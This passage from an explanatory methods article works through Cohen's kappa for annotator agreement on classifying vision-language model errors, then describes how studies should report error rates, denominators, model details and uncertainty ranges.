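They agree on 75 errors. But if each had assigned the same number of labels at random, they would have agreed on "perceptual" in 0.55 × 0.50 of cases and on "other" in 0.45 × 0.50, which adds up to 0.50. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

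κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

With only 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.33 to 0.67. The same 75% agreement would give a kappa of −0.14 if one rater had labeled 90 errors "perceptual" and the other 85, because chance alone would then produce 78% agreement.

In Jin and colleagues' data, three annotators checked the labels on 100 test responses. Annotators A and B each accepted 80 of them, and C accepted 76. A majority accepted 86, which the paper presents as evidence of high quality. But A and B agreed on only 76 responses (a kappa of about 0.25), A and C on 74 (about 0.24), and B and C on 66 (about 0.01). Kappa can be low despite frequent agreement when raters accept nearly everything, but a value of 0.01 means that B and C agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

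Jin and colleagues explain that the annotators mostly disagreed about the type of error, for example whether a wrong number was a misread value or a miscalculation. A misread value is an error of perception and a miscalculation is an error of reasoning, so the annotators disagreed about the distinction that matters most.

Two of the other projects report better agreement, but not on the same task. Cai and colleagues report a kappa of 0.79 for whether errors were marked well enough, not for what type they were. Shi and colleagues report 0.80 on a sample of 300, but their project discards any error with more than one plausible label. Agreement would probably be lower on errors that hadn't been filtered this way.

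Giving raters the test results along with the wrong answer should help, since they would no longer have to guess whether the model had used the chart. They also need "undecided" as an option. When they disagree, a further test is better than a vote. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because two raters who both classify all spatial errors as reasoning errors will agree every time a model gets a mug's position wrong, without knowing why it did.

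### What to report

Suppose a team asks a vision-language model 500 questions about 250 charts. The model answers 480 questions and gets 100 of those wrong. The team classifies 55 of the errors as perceptual and 20 as gap-filling, and leaves 25 undecided.

The report should name the reference, here the spreadsheets behind the charts, and give the denominator for every rate. The model was wrong on 20% of all questions and 21% of those it answered, and 55% of its errors were perceptual. The report should also give the exact model version and date, the prompt wording, the settings, any search tool, and how many times the team repeated each question. It should list response bias on a separate line, with d′ and c for the yes/no questions, because bias describes the whole set of answers.

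Leaving out the 25 undecided errors would raise the perceptual share to 73%, but this assumes that they have the same mix of causes as the rest. It is safer to give a range, from 55% if none of the undecided errors are perceptual to 80% if all of them are. Allowing for chance in a sample of 100 errors widens the range to about 45–87%. Even that is somewhat too narrow if the errors cluster, since one confusing chart may cause two errors. The team can allow for this by resampling whole charts instead of single questions when it calculates the interval.

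Instead of the model version, a study of people should report the participants' diagnoses, medication, eyesight and hearing, and how the researchers recruited them and decided who hallucinates. The test conditions include the exact instructions and what the experimenter told participants to expect.
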